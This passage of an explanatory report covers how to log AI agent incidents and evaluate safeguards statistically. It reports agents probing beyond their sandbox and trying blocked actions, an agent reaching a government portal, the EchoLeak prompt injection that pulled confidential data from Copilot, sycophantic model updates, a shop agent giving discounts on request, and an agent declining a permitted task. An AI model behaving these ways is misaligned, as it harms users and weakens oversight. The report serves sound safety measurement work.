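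Five of the reports also don't record whether the agent stopped or asked for help. In one that does, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. If the report had recorded only the outcome, the agent would appear never to have tried to stop.

Bouke writes the chance of a forbidden effect on a given attempt as e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and b is the chance that the environment lets it through. Suppose the purchasing company's wrongful payments fall from 5 a week to 2 after the approval rule starts. If the log shows that the approval step refused 3 wrongful payments a week, the agents are still proposing 5. If the log shows no refusals, the agents are proposing only 2, so refusals can't explain the fall. A company that logs only completed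 payments can't tell these situations apart. Bouke points out that even a full log doesn't cleanly separate the agents' effect from the environment's, because an agent may change what it tries after something blocks it.

The audit is itself limited, because Bouke chose questions that suit this model and used only the reports that a particular search turned up. But attempts will predictably be missing when people write reports only after something has gone wrong.

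Operators should also log whether each monitor ran. In Wu's assistant, 67 of the automated checks contained no working code and reported a pass every time for months. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught.

Storage costs and privacy limit how long organisations can keep these records. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under a 30-day limit, the early logs of Wu's 60-day failure would have disappeared before anyone found the cause. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that investigators can extend, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases.

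### Keeping a dated log of changes

The company also needs a record of what people changed and when, because any change could confound the results. The record should cover models, prompts, tools, permissions and staff, including who reviews the agents' work. Jarmak adds the retry policy, the code that coordinates the agents and the version of any automated grader, and warns that labelling a result with only the model's name hides much of what teams change.

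Small changes belong in the log too. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. The following month, a change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. These were single chatbots, but the same could happen to a group of agents. If the purchasing company logged only new model versions, it would miss a change like the one to Grok.

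Staff changes are easy to leave out of the log because they happen outside the software. If the clerk who glances over large payments goes on leave, the log should include the dates.

### Dating an incident and its discovery

An incident has at least two important dates: when it began and when someone found it. Bouke's audit includes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September. Most of the reports on incidents during evaluations do not give a detection date.

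Wu argues that a report should include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, since people rather than automated checks caught most of the silent failures in that system. Finding such failures took 10 to 100 times as long as fixing them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found them through audits, manual review or user complaints. Public incidents are not a random sample of all incidents.

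Late discovery makes recent weeks look better than they were. Suppose the purchasing agents make 5 wrongful payments every week, and the company finds 3 of them within four weeks and the other 2 later, but within twelve weeks. The records will show 5 wrongful payments for each week that ended more than twelve weeks ago, but only 3 for a week that ended four weeks ago. The rate will seem to have fallen by 40% although it hasn't changed.

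To avoid this, the company can give every payment the same follow-up time. If it counts only wrongful payments found within four weeks of being made, and leaves out weeks too recent for that follow-up, the count is 3 for every remaining week. It could also wait twelve weeks before analysing the data. Neither method corrects for staff searching more or less thoroughly partway through.

The company should assign a wrongful payment to the week when the money left its account, not the week when a supplier complained. It should also record when the error began. If a forged email led to a change in a supplier's bank details before the approval rule started, and an agent paid the false account afterwards, the payment counts in the new period, but the record should show that the error began before the rule.

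### What an incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" without assuming that agents think like people. In the forged-email case, the email is a contextual factor, the code that lets any agent edit bank details is a system factor, and the agent's failure to notice the sender's strange address is a cognitive error.

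An investigator needs detailed records to tell which factors contributed to an incident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Outsiders can't tell from the public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

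They therefore propose a report that includes system details and a version of the activity log without sensitive data, while the developer keeps the full logs for investigators. Wu and Bouke suggest further items, some of which matter especially with several agents.

| Item in the report | Purchasing example | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant parts of the activity log | The forged email, the edit to the supplier file and the payment instruction | Ezell and colleagues |
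| Exact model and system version, with non-sensitive settings | The model version and settings on the day of the edit | Ezell and colleagues |
| Tools, their versions and what they allow | A supplier database in which agents can edit bank details | Ezell and colleagues |
| Number of agents and how they share information | Six agents with one supplier file | Bouke |
| Whether the agent could complete the task within its limits, and whether it could stop or ask for help | It could have sent the order to a clerk | Bouke |
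| Length of the silent period and who noticed | Three weeks; the supplier complained | Wu |

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak using only public information, so they don't show that fuller reports lead to better diagnoses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists as open questions what incident reports are for and how to balance fixed categories with free text.

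### Classifying cases consistently

Some cases require judgement, so the company needs a written codebook with the definition, rules for unclear cases and examples. The people who classify cases, usually called coders, should not know whether a case comes from before or after the safeguard was introduced. The company can mix cases from both periods and remove dates, model names and approval messages, which would reveal the period.

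At least two coders should classify the same sample independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when most cases fall into one category. Jarmak gives an example in which two coders each pass 90 items out of 100 and fail 10, and agree on 90 items. If they assigned labels independently at those rates, they would both pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

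κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two coders pass every item, they agree 100% of the time, but kappa is undefined because their ratings don't vary. If 1% of payments are wrongful, these coders would also be right 99% of the time, so the test sample should include many suspicious payments. Kappa depends on the share of suspicious payments in the sample, so the company should report both.

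Disagreements between coders can show where the codebook is unclear. In Bouke's audit, two coders agreed on whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits in only 55% of the incident reports (κ = 0.33). When they disagreed, usually one had inferred an answer and the other had put "unknown". They agreed more often on whether the agent stopped safely (77%, κ = 0.62), and Bouke then tightened the rule for that question. A coder may now answer "no" only if the report states that the agent continued, and must otherwise choose "unknown".

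Companies with thousands of payments may use a language model to grade them, but they need to check the payments it passes as well as those it flags. Suppose a grader flags 80% of wrongful payments and 15% of correct ones. Out of 5,000 payments, 50 of them wrongful, it flags 40 wrongful payments and about 740 correct ones. The roughly 4,220 payments it passes include the other 10 wrongful ones, which staff will miss if they review only flagged payments.

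A small random check may also miss them, since a sample of 200 passed payments has about a 62% chance of containing none of the 10. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 200 is still consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%, or about 63 missed errors. Jarmak's solution is to sample more heavily from categories where errors are likely or costly, then weight the results by how common each category is. The purchasing company could check more payments to new suppliers and to accounts that recently changed. It should also record the grader's version, because a new model may flag different payments under the same instructions.

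### A cohort with a defined population

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) borrow the cohort study from medicine. Researchers define a group at the start and follow all its members, including those to whom nothing happens. This lets them calculate rates, which they can't do from a collection of incident reports.

The researchers followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. Each agent worked alone in its own notebook. The researchers measured time in completed tasks because some models work faster than others. The agents completed all 3,600 tasks, so no agent dropped out of the count.

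The researchers tested whether "curiosity" was associated with "probing". Curiosity meant opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't require. Probing meant going beyond the folder, for example by searching the rest of the system or trying a blocked action. The researchers fixed the scoring rules in advance and did not try to infer what an agent intended. A separate language model also scored every task, and its scores closely matched those from the rules (κ = 0.97 for curiosity and 0.95 for probing). A blinded human reviewer agreed on all 50 tasks in a random sample, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

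Curiosity occurred in 23% of tasks and probing in 18%. After adjustment for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had been curious earlier in the same task as if it had not (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an agent had a 15% chance of probing without earlier curiosity, an odds ratio of 1.96 would correspond to a chance of about 26% with it. The analysis accounted for correlation between tasks by the same agent. The confidence interval is wide, and its lower end is close to 1, which would mean no association.

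Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could prevent 25% of probing (5% to 38%), but only if curiosity causes probing. The estimate also assumes that they measured both correctly and that no unmeasured factor explains the association. For example, being stuck might lead an agent to open extra files and then search outside the folder. Limiting its access to the extra files would leave it stuck, so it might still search outside the folder. The study took place in a sandbox, and Jiang and Colditz caution that behaviour and its frequency may differ in deployment.

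The purchasing company could similarly enrol every order from a certain date, follow each for the same number of weeks, and record those that it cancels or loses track of.

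## Comparing outcomes before and after a safeguard

A company with consistent records can compare the rate of incidents before and after it introduces a safeguard. Finding out whether something other than the safeguard could explain the result takes much longer than the calculation.

### The basic calculation

Before anyone sees the results, the company should settle the date the safeguard took effect, the periods to compare, the outcome and the exposure count. Managers who choose the periods after seeing the data can often find a pair that makes the safeguard look good. The effective date should be the first day the safeguard covered every order, which may be later than the day managers announced it. Both periods should contain a similar mix of weekdays, weekends and month-ends.

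Suppose the purchasing company compares the ten weeks before the approval rule with the ten weeks after it. The agents handle 5,000 orders in each period and make 50 wrongful payments in the first and 30 in the second. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates before and after, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of orders. Then p₀ is 1.0%, p₁ is 0.6%, and the difference is −0.4 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

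(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁].

The interval for the absolute change runs from −0.75 to −0.05 percentage points. In relative terms, the rate fell by 40%, with an interval from about 6% to 62%. The company should report both the absolute and relative changes, because "40% fewer wrongful payments" sounds more impressive than "two fewer a week".

The formula assumes that wrongful payments occur independently. If they always came in pairs, because each false account number led to two payments, the company would have seen only 25 independent errors before the rule and 15 after it. The interval would then be about 1.4 times as wide, from −0.89 to +0.09 points, and would include zero.

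Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, list the other explanations a researcher has to consider. They were writing about studies in which pupils take a test before and after a new kind of teaching, but most of their list also applies to agents.

### Outside events

Campbell and Stanley use "history" to mean events, other than the treatment, that happen between the two measurements. Suppose that, in the same month the approval rule takes effect, the purchasing company's bank starts checking whether the name on each payment matches the account. The bank would then stop some payments to forged accounts whether or not a second agent had approved them.

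The company's change log helps to find such events, but it mostly covers changes the company made itself. Zhang and Esposito (2026) ran into this limit in *Reliability of AI Agents* when they studied Zara, a single agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. They used the firm's code repository to reconstruct three releases that changed Zara's behaviour between March and August 2026. The underlying models kept the same version names between releases, but a vendor can alter the model it serves under a fixed name, and the repository would not record that change.

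Other changes also tend to coincide with a new safeguard. Managers who have just dealt with an embarrassing payment may add the approval rule, warn staff about forged emails and clean up the supplier file in the same week. If wrongful payments then fall, the comparison measures the combined effect of all three changes.

### Gradual change in the system

The agents, their memory and their operators may all have been improving before the safeguard was added. Campbell and Stanley call this maturation, and it can make the safeguard appear to have worked even when no single event caused the improvement.

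Suppose wrongful payments were already falling by 0.2 a week, from 5.9 in the first week of records to 4.1 in the tenth, for a total of 50. If the same decline continues, the next ten weeks go from 3.9 to 2.1, for a total of 30. The company would get the same result as in the worked example even if the approval rule had done nothing. Plotting the weekly counts would reveal the decline, and analysts can then use a trend model to adjust for it.

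Agents can also change without a steady trend. Zhang and Esposito found that Zara's measured reliability changed considerably between releases. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from these unexplained changes is as large as the biggest change they observed around any release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts, and other agents may be steadier. But if the purchasing agents drifted at a similar rate, the difference between the ten-week averages before and after the rule could easily include changes the rule didn't cause.

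### Changes in measurement

The recorded number of incidents can change because people search harder, apply a definition differently or switch tools. Campbell and Stanley call this instrumentation.

For example, Zara's scores came from human reviewers, who watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches and scored each one on nine aspects, such as delays and the structure of the conversation. One reviewer worked on every batch. A second joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on average for the same batches. By 10 August, the second reviewer was scoring 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which pulled the average down by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations.

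After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that Zara's score rose by 0.48 standard deviations between 9 May and 10 August. The raw average rose by only 0.13. The raw trend over the whole study was almost flat, so a manager relying on it would have concluded that months of engineering work had achieved nothing. The first reviewer's scores, which need no adjustment, also rose.

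The second reviewer gave lower scores overall but, within the same batches, was about 2 percentage points less likely to flag a critical failure, so a single correction for strictness would not have been enough. If the firm had replaced the first reviewer with the second, Zara would have seemed to get worse overall but safer.

Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one reviewer work on all the batches and that two reviewers score part of each batch. If a language model grades the work, a new version of it counts as a new reviewer. When the purchasing company upgrades its grader, it could also run the new version on a sample of old payments.

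Comparisons are even less reliable when the earlier figure comes from people's memories and the later one from automatic logs. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a tool that traces failures in single-agent workflows back to the step that caused them. In a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, the median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours, based on engineers' survey reports of 47 incidents, to 22 minutes, based on system logs of 156 events. The survey may overstate the earlier time because engineers remember difficult incidents best or count from the first complaint, before the log would start. Guo and colleagues advise caution about the size of the improvement, though they note that all three teams improved. A fall this large probably reflects some real saving, but measuring it would require timing both periods in the same way.

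A burst of searching for failures can also distort a before-and-after comparison. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a list of 118 failures by three AI coding tools that edited one personal repository, nearly all from a six-week period. The largest group was 48 cases of out-of-date documentation, 35 of which came from two full audits on 14 October. A safeguard with no effect would have seemed to cause a surge in failures if introduced the day before the audits, or to end one if introduced the day after.

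### Changes in the work

In Campbell and Stanley's example, the same pupils take both tests. But the purchasing agents get new orders every week, so the orders that arrive after the rule is introduced may be easier or harder than the earlier ones.

Suppose 3% of orders to new suppliers end in a wrongful payment, compared with 0.5% of orders to established ones, and the approval rule has no effect on either rate. In the second period, the company happens to use fewer new suppliers.

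| Orders | Orders before | Wrongful payments before | Orders after | Wrongful payments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New suppliers | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 200 | 6 (3%) |
| Established suppliers | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 4,800 | 24 (0.5%) |
| All | 5,000 | 50 (1.0%) | 5,000 | 30 (0.6%) |

The overall rate falls by 40% although neither kind of order has become safer. Comparing the rates for new and established suppliers separately shows this, provided the company recorded each order's supplier type.

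A safeguard can change which tasks the agents handle. If requiring approval slows orders to new suppliers, staff may start placing those orders by phone. The agents' error rate would then fall, and any mistakes staff made by phone would not appear in the agents' records.

At micro1, software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for jobs posted in August. Zhang and Esposito could not adjust for these changes because the recordings they scored did not include information about the job or the candidate. They doubt that the changes explain the whole improvement, since Zara improved most on the aspects that engineers had worked on. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but recording the job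 type with each score would have been better.

### Regression to the mean

Companies often add safeguards after a bad week. A bad week is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to recur, so the next week tends to be closer to the average with or without the safeguard.

Suppose the purchasing agents make 5 wrongful payments a week on average, and one week they make 11. If the payments occur independently, the chance of 11 or more in a given week is about 1.4%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is roughly even. The managers respond by introducing the approval rule. Wrongful payments will probably fall the next week even if the rule has no effect. The expected number would still be 5, which is 55% lower than 11, and there would be a 98.6% chance of fewer than 11.

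A longer baseline reduces the bad week's effect on the comparison but doesn't eliminate it. The table shows the case where every other week has exactly 5 wrongful payments and the rule has no effect.

| Baseline | Average wrongful payments a week before | Average a week after | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad week only | 11 | 5 | 55% |
| Four weeks, including the bad one | 6.5 | 5 | 23% |
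| Ten weeks, including the bad one | 5.6 | 5 | 11% |
| Ten earlier weeks, without the bad one | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The simplest remedy is to leave out the week that prompted the decision and compare the period after the safeguard was added with the weeks before that one. This works if the bad week was a fluke. If something changed that week, such as the arrival of a faulty model, the earlier weeks are a poor guide to what would have happened without the safeguard. The company should then look for the cause before choosing a baseline. It could also pick the start date for reasons unrelated to the number of incidents, for instance by adding the safeguard at the next scheduled release.

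A rise can also be real but temporary. After adjusting for reviewers and smoothing out some of the noise, Zhang and Esposito estimate that Zara's rate of critical failures was 2.8% in late March, 6.3% in early May and 2.5% in August. If the firm had added a safeguard in May and compared May with August, it would have reported a fall of 60%, even though the August rate was only about 11% lower than the March rate.

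### A worked case: Governor

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) reports a before-and-after comparison in enough detail to check. The comparison covers DunCrew, a single agent that runs on a user's own computer and does tasks such as writing software and searching the web. Deng added a safeguard called Governor, which labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. When the steps form a risky pattern, such as 12 explorations in a row, Governor adds a warning to the model's next prompt. The agent may ignore the warning.

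Deng installed Governor on 31 March 2026 and compared the tasks from 27 to 30 March with those from 31 March to 3 April. The success counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Group | Tasks | Successful tasks | Success rate | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Governor | 101 | 89 | 88.1% | 22.2 |
| After Governor, all tasks | 246 | 232 | 94.3% | 14.0 |
| After Governor, a rule fired | 193 | 186 | 96.4% | 16.3 |
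| After Governor, no rule fired | 53 | 46 | 86.8% | 5.6 |

The success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points. The formula above gives a 95% interval for the change of about −0.8 to +13.1 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or with none.

A chi-square test gives a similar result. It compares the observed counts with those expected if the success rate had been the same throughout. With 26 failures in 347 tasks, the expected numbers are about 7.6 before Governor and 18.4 after it, while the actual numbers were 12 and 14. Summing (observed − expected)²/expected over the failures and successes in both periods gives 3.96, just above the usual threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. Yates's correction reduces each gap between observed and expected by half a task, because the counts can only be whole numbers. This lowers the result to 3.12, below the threshold.

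A result is borderline if it crosses the threshold under one standard method but misses it under another. Deng does not report a test of the overall gain. But Governor uses the corrected test, with the same threshold of 3.84, to decide whether to adjust its own rules, and the overall gain would not pass that test. All these calculations treat the tasks as independent. If one user's tasks belonged to the same few projects, the real uncertainty is greater.

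Deng took some care to account for other changes. He last changed the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, on 24 March, three days before the first task. The tool definitions, skill templates and named model also stayed the same. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that Deng wrote a better prompt. But DunCrew has a persistent memory, which could have improved between the two periods, and the user may have learned to give clearer instructions. Deng also changed Governor after the first version, raising the limit on consecutive explorations from 8 to 12 and switching off a rule that had penalised long tasks, so the later period may cover more than one version of the safeguard.

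The biggest problem with the comparison is that the work differed between the two periods. DunCrew handled about 25 tasks a day in the first four days and about 62 a day in the next four. Elsewhere, Deng gives the usual rate for a single user as about 10 a day. The first period ran from Friday to Monday and the second from Tuesday to Friday, so only the first included a weekend.

Suppose the user gave the agent the same sort of work in the second period as before, with the same 12 failures in 101 tasks, plus 145 simple tasks, of which 2 failed. The total would be 14 failures in 246 tasks, which matches the actual result, even if Governor had no effect. If the simple tasks averaged about 8 steps, they would also explain why the mean length fell from 22.2 to 14.0 steps. This split is invented, but it shows that the overall success rate is weak evidence about a safeguard when the number of tasks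 more than doubles. Comparing tasks of the same type across the two periods would be a much better test.

The reported lengths are also inconsistent. Deng gives a mean of 8.7 steps for all 347 tasks, but 22.2 for the tasks before Governor and 14.0 for those after. The overall mean has to lie between the means of the two parts, and here it should be about 16.4. The paper may count steps in two ways, or its tables may cover different tasks. Until this discrepancy is explained, the claim that Governor made tasks 37% shorter is hard to accept.

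The average number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used per task fell by 44%, from about 275,000 to 154,000. This drop is more striking than the rise in success, but a batch of short, simple tasks would also reduce token use.

Four days of earlier records are also too few to tell whether 88.1% was DunCrew's normal success rate. If the rate was unusually low on those days, regression to the mean would account for some of the gain. Deng acknowledges that the tasks, the user's behaviour and other improvements to the system may all have contributed, and recommends a randomised comparison, which the results give decent reason to run.

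### Comparing tasks that triggered a safeguard with those that didn't

After Governor was introduced, tasks in which a rule fired succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for other tasks. Deng describes the warnings as positively correlated with good outcomes. A useless rule could produce the same pattern, so the correlation does not show that the warnings work.

A task has to last long enough to trigger a rule. If the agent fails at the third step, it can't have made 12 explorations in a row, so the failure goes into the group where no rule fired. Suppose a rule fires at step 12 and has no effect. Out of 100 tasks, 10 fail within the first few steps, 30 succeed before step 12, and 60 reach step 12 and trigger the rule. Of those 60, 58 succeed. The success rate is then 97% for tasks that triggered the rule and 75% for the others.

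Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. In a drug study, patients who start treatment six months after diagnosis must have survived those six months, so they tend to outlive untreated patients even if the drug has no effect.

One of Governor's rules told the agent to wind up long tasks, and all 43 tasks in which this rule fired succeeded. Deng still switched it off, because 97.4% of tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded and there was no reason to cut them short. By the same reasoning, the 98.6% success rate of tasks that triggered the limit on explorations may have little to do with the warning. Deng notes that failures in the group without warnings mostly happened in the first few steps, before any rule could apply.

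Deng could make the comparison fairer by running Governor's rules over the records of the earlier tasks and marking where each rule would first have fired. Earlier tasks that reached that point without a warning could then be compared with later tasks that reached it and got one. Both groups would have survived equally long, so early failures would not count against the tasks without a warning. Changes in the work could still affect the result.

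The bias can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. If the purchasing company sends only suspicious payments for approval, those payments may go wrong more often than the rest even though approval prevents many errors. In either case, the right comparison is between all orders before the safeguard and all orders after it, including those whose payments were never sent for approval.

### Whether the old failure could still have recurred

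A fall in incidents is evidence that a safeguard works only if the situations that used to cause them kept occurring. The company can check this by counting those situations. If forged emails about bank details stopped arriving in the week the approval rule began, ten weeks without a payment to a forged account would not show that the rule worked.

*EnviSmart*

*Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two successive deployments of EnviSmart, a system that prepares and publishes environmental data. In the first, one developer and two colleagues spent several weeks processing an archive of 849 datasets with a single agent, and they checked nearly every step. In the second, one researcher used several agents with separate roles to publish data from 2,452 water-monitoring stations in about two days. Automatic checks and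 a different agent examined the work between stages. They caught an error that had put the stations in the wrong places on a map, before anyone outside saw it.

The two projects involved quite different work. The archive mixed aerial photographs, maps, sensor readings and field surveys, while the stations came in five types and the agents could treat those of one type alike. The second project also reused procedures from the first. Guan and colleagues describe both differences and say that this was not a controlled comparison. They have no count of incidents for the first deployment, so there is no earlier error rate to compare with. They also have no count of how often the agents could have repeated the old mistakes in the second.

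They also report that the agents doing the work noticed none of four errors in their own output, while agents auditing it caught all four. This is weaker evidence for separate roles than it appears, because the list includes only errors that the audits caught and would leave out any that both missed. The map episode still shows that a separate check can stop a serious mistake, which is useful to know before irreversible steps such as publication.

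*Project Vend*

In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run an office shop. The shop lost money in the first phase, in 2025, partly because the agent gave discounts to people who asked for them. For the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and stock, and added another agent as its manager. The shop did better. Customers were still asking for discounts, so the old failure could have recurred. But because Anthropic made several changes, the comparison can't show how much the manager contributed or whether adding only a manager would have helped.

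*Rules for coding agents*

Software teams often respond to an agent's mistake by adding a rule to its instructions and then watching for repeats. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026) added a rule against each of nine types of error and reported no repeats in 74 "session-exposures".

The 74 exposures come from only 11 working sessions, because each session is counted once for every rule already in place. Only four of those sessions were mainly for writing code. The others included code reviews and incident investigations, which gave the agent fewer chances to make most of these errors, or none. For example, one rule concerns how the agent closes a particular kind of network connection, and the agent can't break it in a session where it never opens one. If all 74 exposures were real opportunities for error, the 3/n bound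 would put the error rate below about 4%, but with four opportunities for a given type of error, the exact upper limit is 53%.

There is also no error rate from before the rule, and regression to the mean applies here too. A team writes a rule because an error has just occurred, even if that error is rare. An error that turns up in 5% of sessions has a 66% chance of not appearing in the next eight, even without a rule. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty say that they had no control group and that the result is not causal proof. The result would have been considerably more informative if they had counted how often the agent wrote the relevant kind of code.

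Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a stricter standard, counting a failure as not recurring only if at least seven days passed after the fix without another failure of the same kind. Of the 118 failures, 39 recurred, 8 did not, and 71 had an unknown outcome, in most cases because fewer than seven days had passed. If every unknown outcome is counted as a success, 67% of the failures did not recur. Among the 47 with a known outcome, 17% did not recur. The 17% figure is probably too low, because a repeat can be recorded the next day, while confirming that there was none takes a week. The repeats also do not all count against safeguards, since 57 of the 118 failures led only to a correction of the affected document or record, with no new rule or check.

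To test whether the old failures could still happen, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated the situations behind five of them in copies of the repository from just before each fix. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, attempted each task three times with the fix and three times without it. It declined one task every time on the grounds that more urgent deadlines were near. In three of the other four, the old failure never occurred, with or without the fix. In the remaining task, the agent added a new procedure without updating the number of procedures given elsewhere in the documentation. It made this mistake in all three attempts without the fix and in neither of the two completed attempts with it.

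Three attempts are too few to show that a failure has disappeared, and the recreated tasks may have lacked whatever triggered the original mistakes. The recreated tasks also used different models from the ones that originally failed. But if a newer model no longer makes a mistake, the mistake won't recur with or without a rule against it, so its absence doesn't show that the rule works.

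## Strengthening a before-and-after comparison

Comparing average incident counts before and after a safeguard can't separate the safeguard's effect from a trend that had already begun, because an average hides changes from week to week. A company with weekly counts can estimate the earlier trend and check whether the later weeks depart from it. It can also add comparisons that each rule out a different explanation for a fall in incidents.

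### Interrupted time series

In an interrupted time series, an analyst fits a trend to regular measurements from before a change, extends it past the change, and compares the extension with what happened. The extended trend serves as the counterfactual. The standard equation is

Yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Dₜ + b₃(t − T₀)Dₜ + eₜ

For the purchasing company, the terms mean:

- Yₜ: the number of wrongful payments in week t, where the first week of records is week 0
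- b₀: the expected number in week 0
- b₁: the change per week before the approval rule
- T₀: the week in which the rule starts
- Dₜ: 0 before the rule starts and 1 from then on
- b₂: the immediate change when the rule starts, relative to what the old trend predicts for that week
- b₃: the difference between the weekly change after the rule and the weekly change before it
- eₜ: whatever the other terms don't explain, including chance

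Suppose wrongful payments start at 8 a week and fall by 0.25 every week because staff are gradually correcting the supplier file. The approval rule starts in week 12 and has no effect. Over the twelve weeks before the rule, wrongful payments fall from 8 to 5.25 a week, averaging 6.625. Over the next twelve, they fall from 5 to 2.25, averaging 3.625. The average drops by 45%, but the equation fits these numbers with b₀ = 8, b₁ = −0.25, and both b₂ and b₃ equal to zero, so it correctly shows no effect from the rule.

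If the rule had prevented 2 wrongful payments a week from its first day, the later weekly average would have been 1.625. That is 5 lower than the earlier average, but b₂ would be −2, because the earlier trend accounts for the other 3.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) illustrate the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They use 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with at least 600 a month, and estimate that the ban reduced these admissions by 11%.

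Their original equation mistakenly multiplied b₃ by t instead of t − T₀, and they corrected it in a 2020 *Corrigendum*. The mistake is easy to make and changes what b₂ means. Suppose the approval rule prevents 1 wrongful payment in week 12, and the number prevented rises by 0.1 each week. Its effect in week t is −1 − 0.1(t − 12), or 0.2 − 0.1t. An analyst using the original equation would get b₂ = +0.2 instead of −1, and might report that the rule had at first caused wrongful payments.

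Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to decide what kind of change they expect before they look at the results. For example, an approval rule that refuses bad payments should reduce them immediately. If the rule works mainly because reviewers correct the supplier file, the reduction should be gradual. An analyst who tests several patterns of change and keeps the best-fitting one is more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

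### Counts, autocorrelation and short records

The straight line in the example reaches zero in week 32 and then predicts a negative number of wrongful payments. For counts, analysts usually model the logarithm of the expected number instead:

log E(Yₜ) = log nₜ + b₀ + b₁t + b₂Dₜ + b₃(t − T₀)Dₜ

Here nₜ is the number of orders in week t, and including it turns the count into a rate. The trend becomes a steady percentage change, and e^b₂ gives the immediate change as a ratio. If b₂ is −0.51, for example, the rate drops to 60% of what the trend predicted.

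The choice between a straight line and a percentage trend can change the estimated effect. A curve that falls by a steady percentage from 8 in week 0 to 5.25 in week 11 predicts an average of about 4.1 for the next twelve weeks, while the straight line predicts 3.6. An analyst who used the curve would credit the useless rule with a 12% fall. The two trends differ by less than 0.2 payments a week during the first twelve weeks, so the analyst could not tell from real data which is right.

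The usual model for counts, the Poisson model, assumes that the variance equals the average. Counts often vary more than this, for instance when one false account number leads to several wrongful payments in the same week. Analysts can widen the intervals to match or use a negative binomial model, which estimates the extra variation. In the smoking example, allowing for this extra variation widened the 95% interval for the fall from 8–14% to 5–16%.

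Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If ρ is the correlation between one week's error and the next, a simple model is

eₜ = ρeₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where wₜ is new random variation. A wrong entry that stays in the supplier file for a month would produce this pattern. With ρ = 0.5, twelve weeks tell the company about as much about its average error rate as four or five independent weeks would.

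Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested several ways of handling autocorrelation on simulated data. The estimates of b₂ and b₃ were right on average, but every method underestimated the autocorrelation and so tended to give intervals that were too narrow. The Durbin–Watson test, a common check for autocorrelation, often failed to detect it unless the series was long and the autocorrelation strong. They recommend ordinary regression for series with fewer than 12 time points and restricted maximum likelihood for longer ones. They simulated continuous measurements, so this advice may not fully apply to small weekly counts.

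A short record limits the analysis even without autocorrelation. If wrongful payments in the example vary like independent random counts, comparing the two twelve-week averages gives a 95% interval of about ±1.8 payments a week. Estimating the trend as well doubles the interval to about ±3.6. Since the trend predicts only 5 wrongful payments in the week the rule starts, the company could rule out chance only if the estimated drop were more than 70%.

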